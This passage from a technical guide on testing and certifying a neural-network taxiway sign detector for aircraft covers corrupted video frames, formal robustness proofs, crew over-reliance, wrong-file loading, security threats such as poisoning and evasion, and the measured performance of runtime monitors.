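| Fair | San Francisco, 10, 1.0, 0 | Boston, 12, 1.6, 0.7 | Boston, 14, 1.0, 1.4 | San Diego, 10, 1.3, 1.4 |
| Rain | San Diego, 10, 1.0, 0.7 | San Francisco, 14, 1.3, 1.4 | San Diego, 12, 1.0, 0 | Boston, 14, 1.6, 1.4 |
| Snow | Boston, 12, 1.3, 1.4 | San Diego, 12, 1.3, 0 | San Francisco, 10, 1.6, 0.7 | Boston, 14, 1.0, 0 |
| Fog | San Diego, 14, 1.6, 0 | Boston, 10, 1.0, 1.4 | San Francisco, 14, 1.3, 0.7 | San Francisco, 12, 1.6, 0.7 |

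Pairwise coverage can miss failures that need three conditions at once. The table includes fog at dusk, fog at 14 to 16 metres, and dusk at 14 to 16 metres, but never all three together, although a distant sign in fog and poor light is clearly at risk of being missed. There are 732 combinations of three values, and 16 cases can cover at most 320 of them. A sensible compromise is to test all 48 combinations of weather, time and distance, because all three affect the sign's visibility, and to spread the values of the remaining factors across those cases.

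Testing one image per combination gives full coverage but doesn't show that the network works in every combination. A network that misses 10% of the signs in some combination still passes a single-image test nine times out of ten. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate in a combination is below 10% takes 29 independent images without a miss, or 37,584 images for all 1,296 combinations.

Neither method tests factors missing from the list. Besides night images and longer distances, these categories leave out the direction of the sun, the condition of the sign and dirt on the lens.

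### How a frozen image defeats the twelve-image rule

Tests with corrupted signals show what happens when Pai's assumption of intact, correctly ordered images is false. A frozen image is the most instructive case because each frame still looks normal on its own.

If the video freezes on one image of the sign, the confirmation rule counts the same answer 12 times. At a miss rate of 10% per image, the component fails to confirm one sign in ten, compared with about one in 20,000 when misses are independent. The effect on false alerts is even larger. If the network wrongly detects a sign in 1% of images (an invented figure), the probability of six independent false detections in 12 images is about one in a billion, but a frozen image raises the probability of a false alert to 1%.

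The video can also freeze on an image taken before the sign came into range. All the repeated images then correctly show no sign, and only the remaining live images can contribute detections. With independent misses at a rate of 0.1, the probability of failing to confirm the sign rises quickly with the length of the freeze:

| Images lost to the freeze | Duration | Probability of failing to confirm the sign |
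|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 0.005% |
| 1 | 0.1 s | 0.03% |
| 3 | 0.3 s | 0.8% |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 15% |
| 6 | 0.6 s | 47% |
| 7 or more | 0.7 s or more | 100% |

The designer can base a time limit on the table. If the component declares its output invalid after three identical images, the crew learns of the fault before the rule becomes useless.

A frozen camera feed is easy to detect in principle, because the image numbers stop rising or consecutive images match in every pixel. Sensor noise means that two live images almost never match exactly, even when the aircraft is stationary. But if pre-processing adds the numbers instead of the camera, they keep rising while the camera sends the same image. The engineer should therefore inject the freeze at the camera and again after each stage that handles the images.

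The other corruptions need different checks:

- **Missing images.** The engineer removes single images and longer runs, and also replaces them with black ones, which the network can mistake for scenes without a sign. Post-processing must not fill the gap by counting the previous result twice.
- **Late images.** If every image is one second old, the network can detect the sign in all 12 and the alert will still come about 15 metres too late at top taxi speed. The test has to measure the age of the image behind each result, because the detections themselves look right.
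- **Reordered images.** Pai's rule counts detections in any order, so shuffling the 12 images changes nothing. An old image that replaces a new one does matter. The test is worth keeping in case a later version follows the sign from image to image.
- **Misaligned images.** A transmission error can join the top of one image to the bottom of the next. With the camera from the vibration example, a turn at 10° per second (an invented figure) shifts the scene by 32 pixels between two images. That is more than the 22-pixel width of a distant sign, so the two parts of the sign would no longer touch.

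### Corruption tests on runway images

Published tests on aviation images mostly concern runways seen on approach. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a test set that a sign detector's developers could copy. It starts with 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in training. Applying five corruptions (changed brightness, defocus, a frosted-glass blur, fog and random noise) to each image at three severities produces 33,180 altered images with known correct answers.

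Altering an image does not change the aircraft's recorded position and attitude, so a check that compares only these data with the operational design domain accepts every altered image, even one in which fog hides the runway. The sign detector has the same weakness if it checks only the airport and taxi speed to determine whether conditions are within its limits.

The engineer has to choose an expected response for each severity. Light fog may be a permitted condition that requires a correct answer, while the heaviest fog may require an output marked invalid. The boundary between them should be based on the permitted visibility, because every test would pass if it were set where the network starts to fail.

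All 33,180 images are simulated and show the same 79 runways, so the set is suitable for comparing corruptions but not for estimating a failure rate in service. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which describes an enlarged dataset of runway images, criticises landing studies more generally for relying on proprietary data or a single simulator and for rarely describing their operational design domain in detail. An applicant who cites such results for a different camera or airport has to show that they apply to that camera or airport.

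Corruptions can also act together. Elboher and colleagues tested the Airbus classifier with noise and brightness changes at the same time, which is closer to what a real camera produces in poor light than either alone. The network was less sensitive to brightness and contrast than to noise. They find this somewhat reassuring, because better cameras and filtering can reduce some of the noise, while nobody can control the light outdoors.

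### Injecting false perceptions whatever their cause

Glare, a dead pixel and a gap in the training data can all cause a network to miss the same sign. To learn how a missed sign affects the aircraft, an engineer can change the network's output directly instead of altering the image. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) describe a framework they built to do this for driving systems. It alters the list of detected objects as it passes from perception to control, so it works with any camera or network. They call the altered perceptions hallucinations.

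In the simulation, a driverless car has to find a gap and cross a one-way street on which five other cars have right of way. The simulation ran 8,695 times without injected errors and 9,661 times with them. Collisions occurred in about 1.3% of the runs without injected errors and 3.9% of the runs with them (calculated from the published odds). The table compares the odds of a collision for each type of injected error with the odds when no errors were injected.

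| Injected error | What the controller receives | Odds of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One real car is absent | 5.2 times |
| Blind region | All cars in a sector 40° to 60° wide are absent | 4.9 times |
| Angular drift | All positions are rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.5 times |
| Phantom | A car that does not exist | 2.2 times |
| Latency | Data freeze, then arrive late | 1.8 times |
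| Linear drift | All distances are wrong by the same random factor | 1.5 times, which could be chance |

A delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision. Engineers can use this kind of result to set a limit for a requirement before the network exists. In the sign detector's case, an aircraft at top taxi speed travels 9 metres during a 0.58-second delay, and the design has no spare distance once it has collected 12 images.

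Individual errors had very different effects, which the averages don't show. Rotating the positions by 25° to the right raised the odds of a collision sevenfold, while no rotation to the left clearly changed them. Injecting an error that involved the third car reduced collisions. Nascimento and colleagues attribute such differences to the layout of the scenario, which is a good reason to repeat the sign detector's tests with signs on both sides, in turns and at several speeds.

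The reported distances do not fit the described method. In half of the conditions, the program decided once per run whether to inject the error, with a probability between 1% and 50%, so only about 18% of these runs should have contained an error. Yet the shortest distance to another car averaged 1.73 metres less than the 8.62 metres in runs without injection. To cause this difference alone, the errors would have had to reduce the distance by about 9.5 metres in the runs that contained them, which is more than the whole distance. Something else probably differed between the two sets of runs, and it may have affected the collision counts too. Comparing the injected runs with each other avoids this problem. Among those runs, the odds of a collision were 13 times as high at an injection probability of 50% as at 1%.

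To apply the method to the sign detector, an engineer would replace the detector's output with a missed sign, a false sign, a late result or a frozen one, and record whether the aircraft stops in time. This shows how severe each wrong output is but not how often the network will produce one, so the engineer still needs the tests with images.

### What formal proofs add and where they stop

Tests with altered images can only sample the possible disturbances. Formal verification can cover all disturbances of a defined kind, because a program searches mathematically for one that changes the network's answer and either finds it or proves that none exists. The usual property is local robustness. In the definition given by Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *DEM*, a network is locally robust at an image x₀ if

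class(x) = class(x₀) for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε in every pixel i.

The definition requires the answer to stay the same even if it is wrong, so a network that never reports a sign counts as robust at every image. Elboher and colleagues avoid this problem by starting only from images that the network classified correctly.

They also use a simple construction to test brightness. They add one input, b, to the network and connect it to every pixel, so that each pixel becomes xᵢ + b. The verifier then has to search over one number instead of 1,024. For contrast, each pixel becomes

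μ + c × (xᵢ − μ),

where μ is a fixed average brightness and c the contrast factor. If some change of up to 10% alters the answer, the same change is also available when the limit is 20%, and a proof for 20% also covers 10%. By using this rule, they avoided about 60% of the searches.

A proof is most useful for small disturbances, where the network should give the same answer as before. If the network is provably robust to brightness changes of 10% at a test image, no further tests of such changes are needed at that image. If the search finds a counterexample, the developer can examine that image and perhaps add it to the training data.

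However, each proof covers only one image, so each new scene needs its own. Elboher and colleagues allowed more than six hours for each search and 80 hours for each image, but the noise and brightness analysis still ran out of time on 48 of 1,145 images. Katz and colleagues add that verifiers need access to the network's internal parameters and support only certain kinds of network.

Image size is a bigger obstacle for the sign detector. The Airbus classifier works on images of 32 by 32 pixels, made by cropping the region around an object and shrinking it. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) uses the same size for runway images, to stay within what current verifiers can handle. If the full camera image were shrunk to a width of 32 pixels, a sign originally 22 pixels wide would be only about a third of a pixel wide. The sign therefore has to be found before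 the image is cropped, and the proof doesn't cover that step.

The runway study also replaces detection with the simpler task of deciding whether a runway is visible. It counts runways of more than 25 pixels as visible and those of less than one pixel as absent, and leaves out those in between. This separates the classes cleanly, but the small and distant runways it omits are likely to be the hardest to recognise.

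The mathematical model of a disturbance may also differ from the real disturbance. The contrast formula scales contrast by the same factor across the whole image, whereas fog reduces the contrast of distant objects more. With a visibility of 200 metres, an object 20 metres away keeps 74% of its contrast and a sign at 85 metres keeps 28%. A proof for uniform contrast changes doesn't cover such an image.

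Some systems process the network's output further, and a proof about the network may not hold for the final result. In the landing system described in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026), a network proposes several possible runways, a selection step takes the one with the highest confidence, and a geometric calculation turns its corner points into the aircraft's position. If two parallel runways have confidences of 0.91 and 0.90, a disturbance that shifts each by 0.01 can reverse their order, so that the position is calculated from the wrong runway, even though a proof that each confidence changes by at most 0.01 would still be true. The sign detector's post-processing is easier to include, because a proof that all 12 answers stay the same also proves that the count does.

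When a full proof is infeasible or too strict, Katz and colleagues describe a probabilistic version, which measures the share of randomly disturbed images that keep their class. This suits camera noise, since a pattern that occurs once in a trillion images hardly matters on an aircraft. It is much less useful against an attacker, who would look for that pattern. The share also depends on how the tester samples the disturbances, and real disturbances are rarely uniform over a range.

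### Is poor robustness a fault in the requirements?

Machine learning researchers usually treat robustness as a property separate from accuracy on new data. Pai disagrees. He argues that when a network fails on a disturbed or abnormal input, its developers defined the operational design domain and the frequencies of its inputs inadequately. DO-178C takes a similar view of conventional software, where a lack of robustness points to inadequate requirements. Pai therefore wants abnormal inputs included in the domain and their failures counted in the same error budget:

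total error = error from poor robustness + error on other new inputs.

With this approach, every failed robustness test leads back to a requirement that someone can correct, and developers cannot dismiss a missed detection in fog as an unfair test. It also works well for small disturbances, because a single requirement such as "the answer shall not change if any pixel changes by up to 1%" covers more patterns than anyone could list.

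Applying the sum to single images, as Pai's formula does, can mislead engineers because abnormal inputs such as glare can cause failures throughout an encounter while barely raising the average. Failures from abnormal inputs therefore need a limit per encounter.

The main objection to this claim is that nobody can list all abnormal inputs or say how often each occurs. NASA's *Off Nominal Testing* includes unpredicted sequences of events among the causes of unexpected behaviour, and developers cannot specify a sequence that nobody has predicted. The claim also predicts nothing if developers can blame the requirements after every surprise. The requirement "reject everything outside 0 to 30 knots" covers every abnormal speed, including those nobody thought of, and one line of code can apply it. "Declare every image outside the operational design domain invalid" also covers every abnormal image,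 but no simple check can decide which images are outside the domain.

Pai's view is therefore a good rule for handling known failures, but it gives little reason to think the requirements are complete. Developers can add abnormal inputs from incidents and service records to the list and rerun the tests after each addition. For inputs still missing from the list, the aircraft depends on a monitor that recognises unfamiliar images or on a fallback that works without the camera.

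## Testing for misuse by crews, maintainers and intruders

When the sign detector has no camera, the fallback is the crew's own lookout, which works only if the crew still keeps one. Misuse means using a system outside its intended conditions or procedures, by mistake or on purpose, and the tests for it depend on who is responsible. A crew may rely on the alert more than its designers intended, or use it at an airport where nobody tested it. A mechanic may load the wrong model or calibration file. An intruder may deliberately alter images, training data or stored parameters. ED-324 leaves out human factors and information security, so applicants must find requirements for these elsewhere, mainly in EASA's concept paper and the standards for airworthiness security.

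### How reliance links the pilot to the alert

In the fault tree for an unnoticed sign, an AND gate joins the detector's miss and the pilot's miss, so the pilot's miss rate must be the rate when no alert comes. Installing the detector may change how pilots look out. Those who have learned that it finds the signs may spend the taxi reading checklists, and if they take silence to mean that the way is clear, they miss the sign because the detector missed it. A miss rate measured in pilots who have never had alerts leaves out this effect.

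The table continues the fog example and adds a pilot who relies on the alerts. When no alert comes, this pilot misses 1 sign in 100 in clear air and 30 in 100 in dense fog. All the rates are invented, and the pilot is assumed to obey every alert.

| Conditions | Detector misses | Pilot without a detector misses | Both miss, lookout unchanged | Both miss, reliant pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
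| Dense fog | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Clear air, detector failed silently | Every sign | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

In clear air, a pilot who relies on a working detector does far better than a pilot without one. In dense fog, the pilot and detector together miss 15% of signs, whereas the pilot alone would miss 10%, so the detector makes the aircraft less safe. If the detector misses a share q of the signs, it does more harm than good once reliance multiplies the pilot's miss rate by more than 1/q. A detector that misses half the signs is therefore harmful if reliance more than doubles the pilot's miss rate, and one that has failed silently is harmful at any level of reliance. If 0.5% of encounters occur in dense fog, reliance triples the overall probability that both miss a sign, from 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 7.5 × 10⁻⁴.

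Crews' reliance on the alert can also undermine the hazard assessment. Silent loss of the alert counts as minor only because the pilot's lookout is the primary barrier. If crews stop looking out, the same loss could become major, which would tighten the safety objective from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour and raise the development assurance level from D to C.

### What experiments show about reliance

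*Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of dependence that designers need to distinguish: compliance, which means acting when an aid raises an alarm, and reliance, which means holding back when it stays silent. Sixty-eight participants monitored simulated drones with a collision avoidance aid that tended either to miss conflicts or to raise false alarms. They complied more with the aid that missed conflicts and relied more on the silence of the aid that raised false alarms. Their trust fell by a similar amount with both.

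The sign detector's confirmation threshold may therefore affect the crew's behavior as well as the error rates. If pilots behave like these participants, the extra false alerts from a lower threshold will make them respond less readily to alerts and rely more on the absence of alerts. A questionnaire about trust would not reveal this difference. The size of the effect may be different in an approved aircraft system, because experiments of this type have commonly used aids that are wrong about 30% of the time, far more often than such a system.

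In 1992, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters followed the advice although other instruments contradicted it, compared with a quarter of those using a paper checklist. *Enhancing Pilot-Autopilot Collaboration in Cruising Operations Through Task Allocation* describes an experiment in which 24 cadet pilots each flew an A320 simulator fully automated, with automatic thrust off, and manually. They reacted faster with automatic thrust off than in fully automated flight, and their workload did not rise significantly. Giving pilots a small continuous task may keep them alert, but results from cadets in cruise are weak evidence of how airline crews would behave while taxiing.

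Zhang (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, attributes inappropriate reliance partly to the design of decision aids, many of which present a finished recommendation and ignore the rest of the pilot's decision process. Zhang compared such recommendations with continuous support in an experiment where 32 professional pilots decided whether to divert a flight. An alert consisting only of "no entry" is close to a finished recommendation. Showing the sign's position would at least give the pilot something to check against the view outside.

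None of these experiments measured airline crews taxiing with a sign alert, so an applicant who claims that the pilot remains an independent barrier needs a dedicated test.

### Failing the alert in front of a crew

EASA considers users over-reliant on a system when they cannot oversee it, and its concept paper asks applicants to use requirements-based tests to verify that they can. The paper also describes two errors that such tests can provoke. In an error of omission, users leave a task undone because they think the system is doing it. In an error of commission, they act on a wrong output without questioning it.

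| Scenario | What the tester does | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Silent failure | Suppresses the alert for a clearly visible sign | Whether the crew notices the sign, at what distance, and where the aircraft stops |
| False alert | Triggers an alert where there is no sign | Whether the crew brakes, how long it takes to recognise the error, and how it responds to the next correct alert |
| Late alert | Delays the alert by one second | Reaction time and stopping position |
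| Announced failure | Displays the message that the alert is unavailable | Whether the crew slows down and looks out more, and whether it still does so ten minutes later |
| Use outside the domain | Sets the flight at an unapproved airport, or at night if the domain excludes it | Whether the crew knows the alert does not apply, and whether it stops depending on it |

Some of the pass criteria come from the design, which allows the pilot 3 seconds to react. At top taxi speed this leaves no spare distance, so each additional second carries the aircraft 15 metres too far. If reaction times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, 16% of reactions exceed the limit even though the mean is within it. The test report should therefore give the whole distribution.

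EASA's objectives on failure management call for a system that diagnoses its failure, informs the user, proposes a solution and helps carry it out. If a camera fails, the detector can do this by displaying "alert unavailable, taxi visually". If the network fails to recognise a sign, the detector can do none of this, because no part of the system has detected a failure. An applicant could therefore meet these objectives for every hardware fault without testing for undetected misses. EASA's objectives on user errors build on a certification rule, CS 25.1302, which assumes that the crew acts in good faith. That assumption covers a crew that taxis faster because it trusts the alert, but not a crew that sabotages the detector.

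Use outside the domain needs particular care. The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' organisation quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, warns that AI systems may stop giving answers at the limits of their domain, or produce invented ones, without any warning to the user. African Pilot (2026) reports on a paper in which pilots' organisations call human perception decisive in those situations and name over-reliance as the danger. A crew that relies too much on the system may therefore be least effective as a backup when the aircraft most depends on it. A conference paper by EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask each applicant what the system should not be used for. The tester can turn each answer into a scenario, giving the crew only the manuals and training it would have in service.

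A crew can be surprised by a silent failure only once, so each crew supplies one result. If 32 crews all noticed the sign, the true miss rate could still be as high as 9%, with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 crews. Comparing crews who have the detector with crews who don't is more practical, but it reveals only large effects. If the detector raised the miss rate from 10% to 40%, a test with 32 crews in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Measuring the distance at which pilots first look at the sign gives more information per crew than counting misses.

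Simulator tests probably also underestimate reliance. At the budgeted rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign and two signs per flight, the detector misses one sign in 2,500 flights. A pilot who makes 400 flights a year would see a miss about once in six years, and can't build up the same confidence in an afternoon in a simulator. In its concept paper, EASA asks applicants to decide which data to record in service and to set thresholds that show whether design assumptions still hold. One of those assumptions is that the crew keeps a lookout. Flight recorders won't show where pilots look, but a rise in taxi speed after the detector's introduction would be an early warning that they are looking out less.

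### Loading the wrong model

A maintenance error is hardest to notice when the wrong file loads and runs normally. A damaged file usually fails its checksum, but last year's approved model has a valid checksum and the right format and size. With that model installed, the detector still processes every image and may miss only the type of sign that the update was meant to add. A calibration file from another aircraft loads just as easily and can shift every position that the detector reports.

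In its concept paper, EASA calls for strict version control so that only tested and approved models enter service. According to Halldale, EASA also expects any update to be controlled and documented. Both measures cover only what the manufacturer releases, so the aircraft still needs a check on what the mechanic has loaded.

The check has to compare the whole set of files with a list of approved sets, because files that are valid individually can be wrong together. Suppose the detector uses four files (model, pre-processing settings, camera calibration and confirmation threshold) and each exists in three versions. There are 81 combinations, and perhaps only three are approved. Starting from each approved set and replacing one file at a time with each of its other versions gives 24 wrong sets, few enough to test them all. The tester should add some cases that need more than a change of version:

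- a calibration file of the right version but for another aircraft's camera
- a development model that nobody approved, in the correct format
- a load interrupted halfway, leaving new and old files mixed
- two channels with different approved versions, or with the same wrong one

In every case the system should not enable the alert, even after a restart, and should give a message that identifies the wrong file. The tester should also replace the computer with a spare from the store, since the spare's files may be correct for a different aircraft.

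Running a stored test image through the network provides a second check, but almost any version of the network will identify a clear picture of a sign correctly. Comparing the network's raw scores with stored values is more sensitive, because a frozen model reproduces its scores exactly and two versions rarely produce the same ones. This check covers the calibration only if the image enters before the stage that uses the calibration file. Even then, it cannot detect that a camera with the correct file is mounted crookedly. To detect that, the mechanic needs a target at a known position in front of the aircraft.

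In a two-channel system, a mechanic following a wrong instruction can load the same outdated model into both channels, and the comparator will detect no difference. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft far from diversion airports already avoid having one person do the same job on both engines during one maintenance visit. The same rule would suit the two channels. To test the procedure, the engineer can give mechanics a kit that contains a plausible wrong file and count how many notice it before the computer detects it.

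### Where safety assessment hands over to security

Loading an outdated file is a safety matter if a mechanic does it by mistake and a security matter if someone does it to cause harm. According to EU-LAC APP's *Cybersecurity in Aviation and ATM insights COCESNA ACCSA*, airworthiness security concerns intentional unauthorised electronic interaction with the aircraft. The European rule for large aeroplanes, CS 25.1319, quoted in DMD Solutions' *Cybersecurity Requirements for Airborne Systems*, requires protection against such interaction. Applicants must identify, assess and mitigate the security risks and provide procedures that maintain the protections in service.

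DO-326A (ED-202A) sets out the security process for design, DO-356A (ED-203A) gives the methods, and DO-355A (ED-204A) covers the work after entry into service. The safety assessors supply the failure conditions and their severities. The security assessors then work out who could cause each one, through which connection, and which safeguards could stop them. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* expresses the risk as a combination of the level of threat and the severity of the result. If the risk is unacceptable, the applicant adds protection, evaluates its effectiveness and repeats the assessment until every remaining risk is acceptable.

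The level of threat replaces the failure rate because an attacker does not pick faults at random. Pai's failure probability weights each error by how often its input occurs in service, but that frequency no longer matters when an attacker can find an input that the model gets wrong and supply it. The same applies to stored parameters. If one bit in 100,000 is dangerous, a random upset has a 10⁻⁵ probability of causing harm, but a network with 200 million bits has 2,000 dangerous ones, and an intruder needs only one of them. Schmedding and colleagues found that targeted faults did more harm than random ones, which hints at this difference.

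An engineer cannot multiply the two channels' failure probabilities to find the chance that both fail, since an intruder who can reach both may attack them together. Past attacks are a poor guide to future ones, because one published weakness can suddenly make an attack easy on every aircraft that runs the same model.

EASA's concept paper names several kinds of attack. An evasion attack makes small changes to the input that cause a large change in the output. Poisoning alters the training data so that the model learns behaviour the attacker has chosen. In an oracle attack, someone sends the model many inputs and studies the answers, often to prepare another attack. Other inputs can overload the component and delay its results. An intruder could also alter the stored parameters directly.

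Each point of attack needs its own protection and test. A checksum stored beside the model catches accidental damage, but an intruder who changes the model can calculate a new one. The intruder can't do the same with a digital signature as long as the signing key is kept off the aircraft, and the tester should confirm that the computer rejects an altered model with a correct checksum. A signature doesn't reveal poisoned training data, because the manufacturer unknowingly signs the model trained on it. Finding poisoned data requires records of where the data came from and a test set from a separate source. EASA also mentions STRIP, a technique that blends an image with others and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant. STRIP can expose a hidden trigger only if one of the tested images contains it.

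Tampering with the sign itself may fall outside both processes. According to the entry for ED-202 in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, unauthorised interaction includes malware but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. Someone who paints over part of a sign does not touch any aircraft electronics, and a safety assessor who considers only weather and wear will leave this case out. EASA's description of evasion is broad enough to cover it. The applicant should explicitly assign it to one team.

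### Joint or separate analysis

The argument for assessing security separately from safety is that the two need different expertise and methods. A companion document to DO-326, quoted in AFuzion's *DO-326B / ED-202B Intro to Aviation Cyber-Security White Paper*, calls airworthiness security "its own discipline", with its own analysis techniques. A fault tree that used invented attack rates would look more precise than it was. Security assessments also become outdated even when the design stays the same, and EASA expects protection to degrade faster for learned components than for standard aviation technology. If one document covered both safety and security, each newly discovered attack would mean reopening the safety assessment, and everyone who needed the fault tree could read about the security weaknesses.

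Safety and security should be analysed together because a measure that helps one can harm the other. Many computers prevent the installation of older software so that an intruder cannot restore a version with a known weakness. Such a rule would have blocked the A320 remedy of November 2025, which was to reinstall an earlier version. A security monitor that disables both channels when it detects a possible intrusion is also a common cause of failure, because a false alarm would disable both.

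Separate safety and security assessments are still better, provided the teams exchange more than a list of severities. The safety team should give the security team the AND gates from its fault trees and the list of sources the channels share, because a data loader that serves both channels is an obvious target. The security team should submit each protective measure to common mode analysis before anyone builds it. Both teams should attend the wrong-file tests and include one where the approved version is older than the installed one.

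## Testing monitors and fallbacks and using the results in the safety assessment

A computer designed not to run with the wrong model file protects the aircraft only if its file check works and the crew can taxi safely without the alert. A runtime monitor checks inputs, outputs or internal values during operation and can block or replace the output. It likewise protects the aircraft only if its check works and the aircraft remains safe after the monitor steps in. Engineers measure a monitor's performance by its detection coverage, the share of dangerous faults or errors that it catches in time. They also need to test the fallback, which takes over after the monitor blocks an output.

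### What the safety argument rests on

Fenn and colleagues compare several ways to combine a learned component with conventional parts. Three of them would suit the sign detector.

| Arrangement | In the sign detector | What the safety argument rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | Camera, network and alert | The learned component's own failure probability and assurance |
| Channel with a monitor | The monitor withdraws the alert and tells the crew | Detection coverage; a crew that taxis safely without the alert |
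| Channel with a monitor and a switch to a conventional function | The system switches to an alert that uses the aircraft's position and an airport map | Detection coverage; the switch; a fallback that works wherever the monitor may call on it |

In a single-channel design, the learned component has to meet the whole safety objective and the full DAL. Fenn and colleagues consider this design acceptable only where the safety requirements are minimal. Adding a monitor replaces wrong outputs with missing ones, which helps only if losing the function is less serious than a wrong result. They also describe a backup that takes over when the main function reports its own failure, but they know of little evidence that learned components can diagnose themselves.

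Engineers use the term "runtime assurance" for switching to a fallback when a monitor detects misbehaviour. The main standard for it is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), which may also suit some functions of crewed aircraft. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) explains the draft of this edition. At every operating point, the designer needs both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designer has to add it or prohibit operation. For example, the sign detector's monitor might work perfectly at an airport without a digital map, but there would be no map-based alert to switch to.

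The sources disagree about how much assurance the network itself needs. Nagarajan and colleagues present runtime assurance as a way to use functions that could not be certified alone, provided that the monitor, switch and fallback all meet the assurance level the function requires. Fenn and colleagues start from established practice for civil aircraft. They still require at least DAL C for the network in a DAL A function, and they also want proof that no network failure can disable the monitor. Applicants seeking to certify an airliner should plan for the stricter rule unless their certification authority agrees otherwise.

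Runtime assurance has a good record where engineers can state in physical terms what is unsafe and what to do about it. ASTM's first example is a system that prevents collisions with the ground by comparing the flight path with the terrain and pulling up when necessary. Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues, in *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, cite a similar condition from an earlier report: a certified backup works only if a traditional algorithm exists for the task and can reliably evaluate the learned component. They also mention a simulated taxiing system in which runtime assurance could let a learned centreline tracker continue, or could slow or stop the aircraft.

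No traditional algorithm recognises signs in camera images as well as a network does, so the sign detector's fallback has to use other information, in this case a map. If the map-based alert were good enough everywhere, the aircraft would not need the network. Fenn and colleagues raise this objection against a related design. The network is useful where the map is wrong, for example because the airport has just closed a taxiway, but the fallback will fail in those same places.

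### Three kinds of monitor and what they miss

An input-domain check compares the current conditions with the operational design domain, or the image with the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tested one check of each kind on a runway detector. The condition check accepts an image only if the aircraft's position and attitude lie within the permitted approach path. The image check measures brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges, and rejects an image if any of these is more extreme than in almost all the training images.

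Neither check can catch an error on an ordinary image in permitted conditions. The image check also has four values that summarize the whole image, so snow on a distant sign alone would hardly change them. A sign 22 pixels wide fills about 0.02% of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image.

An output plausibility check compares the result with what is physically possible. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, gives requirements for the first version of the Runway Sign Classifier. These requirements cover signs 10 to 30 pixels high, so a monitor could reject a box 60 pixels high. It could also reject results in which a sign jumps across the image or briefly vanishes. But most stretches of taxiway have no no-entry sign, so "no sign" is nearly always plausible. The check cannot catch a consistently missed sign unless a map or another source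 shows that one should be there.

A confidence-based check can use the values inside the network as well as its confidence score. The runway study recorded the last-layer values for correct detections in training, grouped them, and stored the range of each group. In operation, the monitor rejects a detection whose values lie outside every stored range. If the network detects nothing, the monitor has no detection to examine.

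The method that Katz and colleagues propose tests the stability of an answer instead:

1. Run the network on the image.
2. Make k copies of the image, each with small random changes of at most ε per pixel.
3. Run the network on every copy and count how many answers match the original.
4. Accept the answer if the count exceeds a threshold, which can differ between classes.

The developer chooses ε and the thresholds beforehand, using images that the network classifies correctly and images altered by an attack program. The method can detect an attack because the altered image usually lies in a small pocket of wrong answers, and the network gives most nearby images a different answer. If fog hides a sign, the network will probably answer "no sign" for all the copies, and the monitor will accept the miss. The method also takes computing time, because with 100 copies of each image and ten images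 a second, the processor would have to run the network about 1,000 times a second. Katz and colleagues pass suspicious results to a human expert, who would have no time to examine them while the aircraft taxis towards a sign.

### Measured detection and false alarm rates

The runway study tested its monitors on 2,212 simulated images. Without a monitor, the network was wrong on 20.2% of them, either missing the runway or placing a box badly.

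| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they also rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, so the monitors improved on random rejection by about seven percentage points. An output that passed all three checks was only slightly more likely to be correct than one from the network alone.

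Some of these rejections are not real false alarms, because the condition check is supposed to reject images outside the permitted approach path even when the network handles them correctly. The monitors were also deliberately simple. Availability is still too low for safety-critical use, according to the study.

Tests with altered images revealed a weakness that the averages hide:

| Altered images | Network wrong | Image statistics: errors caught / correct answers rejected | Internal values: errors caught / correct answers rejected |
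|---|---|---|---|
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Heaviest fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Strongest noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

In strong noise, the image monitor rejected everything, which is the right response if such noise lies outside the domain. The monitor that checks internal values flagged only 6% of the errors, because the noise distorted those values. In medium blur, the network made almost twice as many errors as usual, and both monitors flagged a smaller share of the errors than of the correct answers. A fault tree that multiplied the network's error rate by a monitor's average miss rate would be wrong in both conditions.

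### Injecting faults into the monitor and the switch

Altered images test whether a working monitor reacts. The engineer must also find out what happens when the monitor, the switch or the fallback is itself faulty.

| Injected fault | What the engineer looks for |
|---|---|
| Monitor stuck at "valid" | Whether a self-test finds the fault before the next flight |
| Monitor stuck at "invalid" | Whether the crew gets a steady message and maintenance a fault report |
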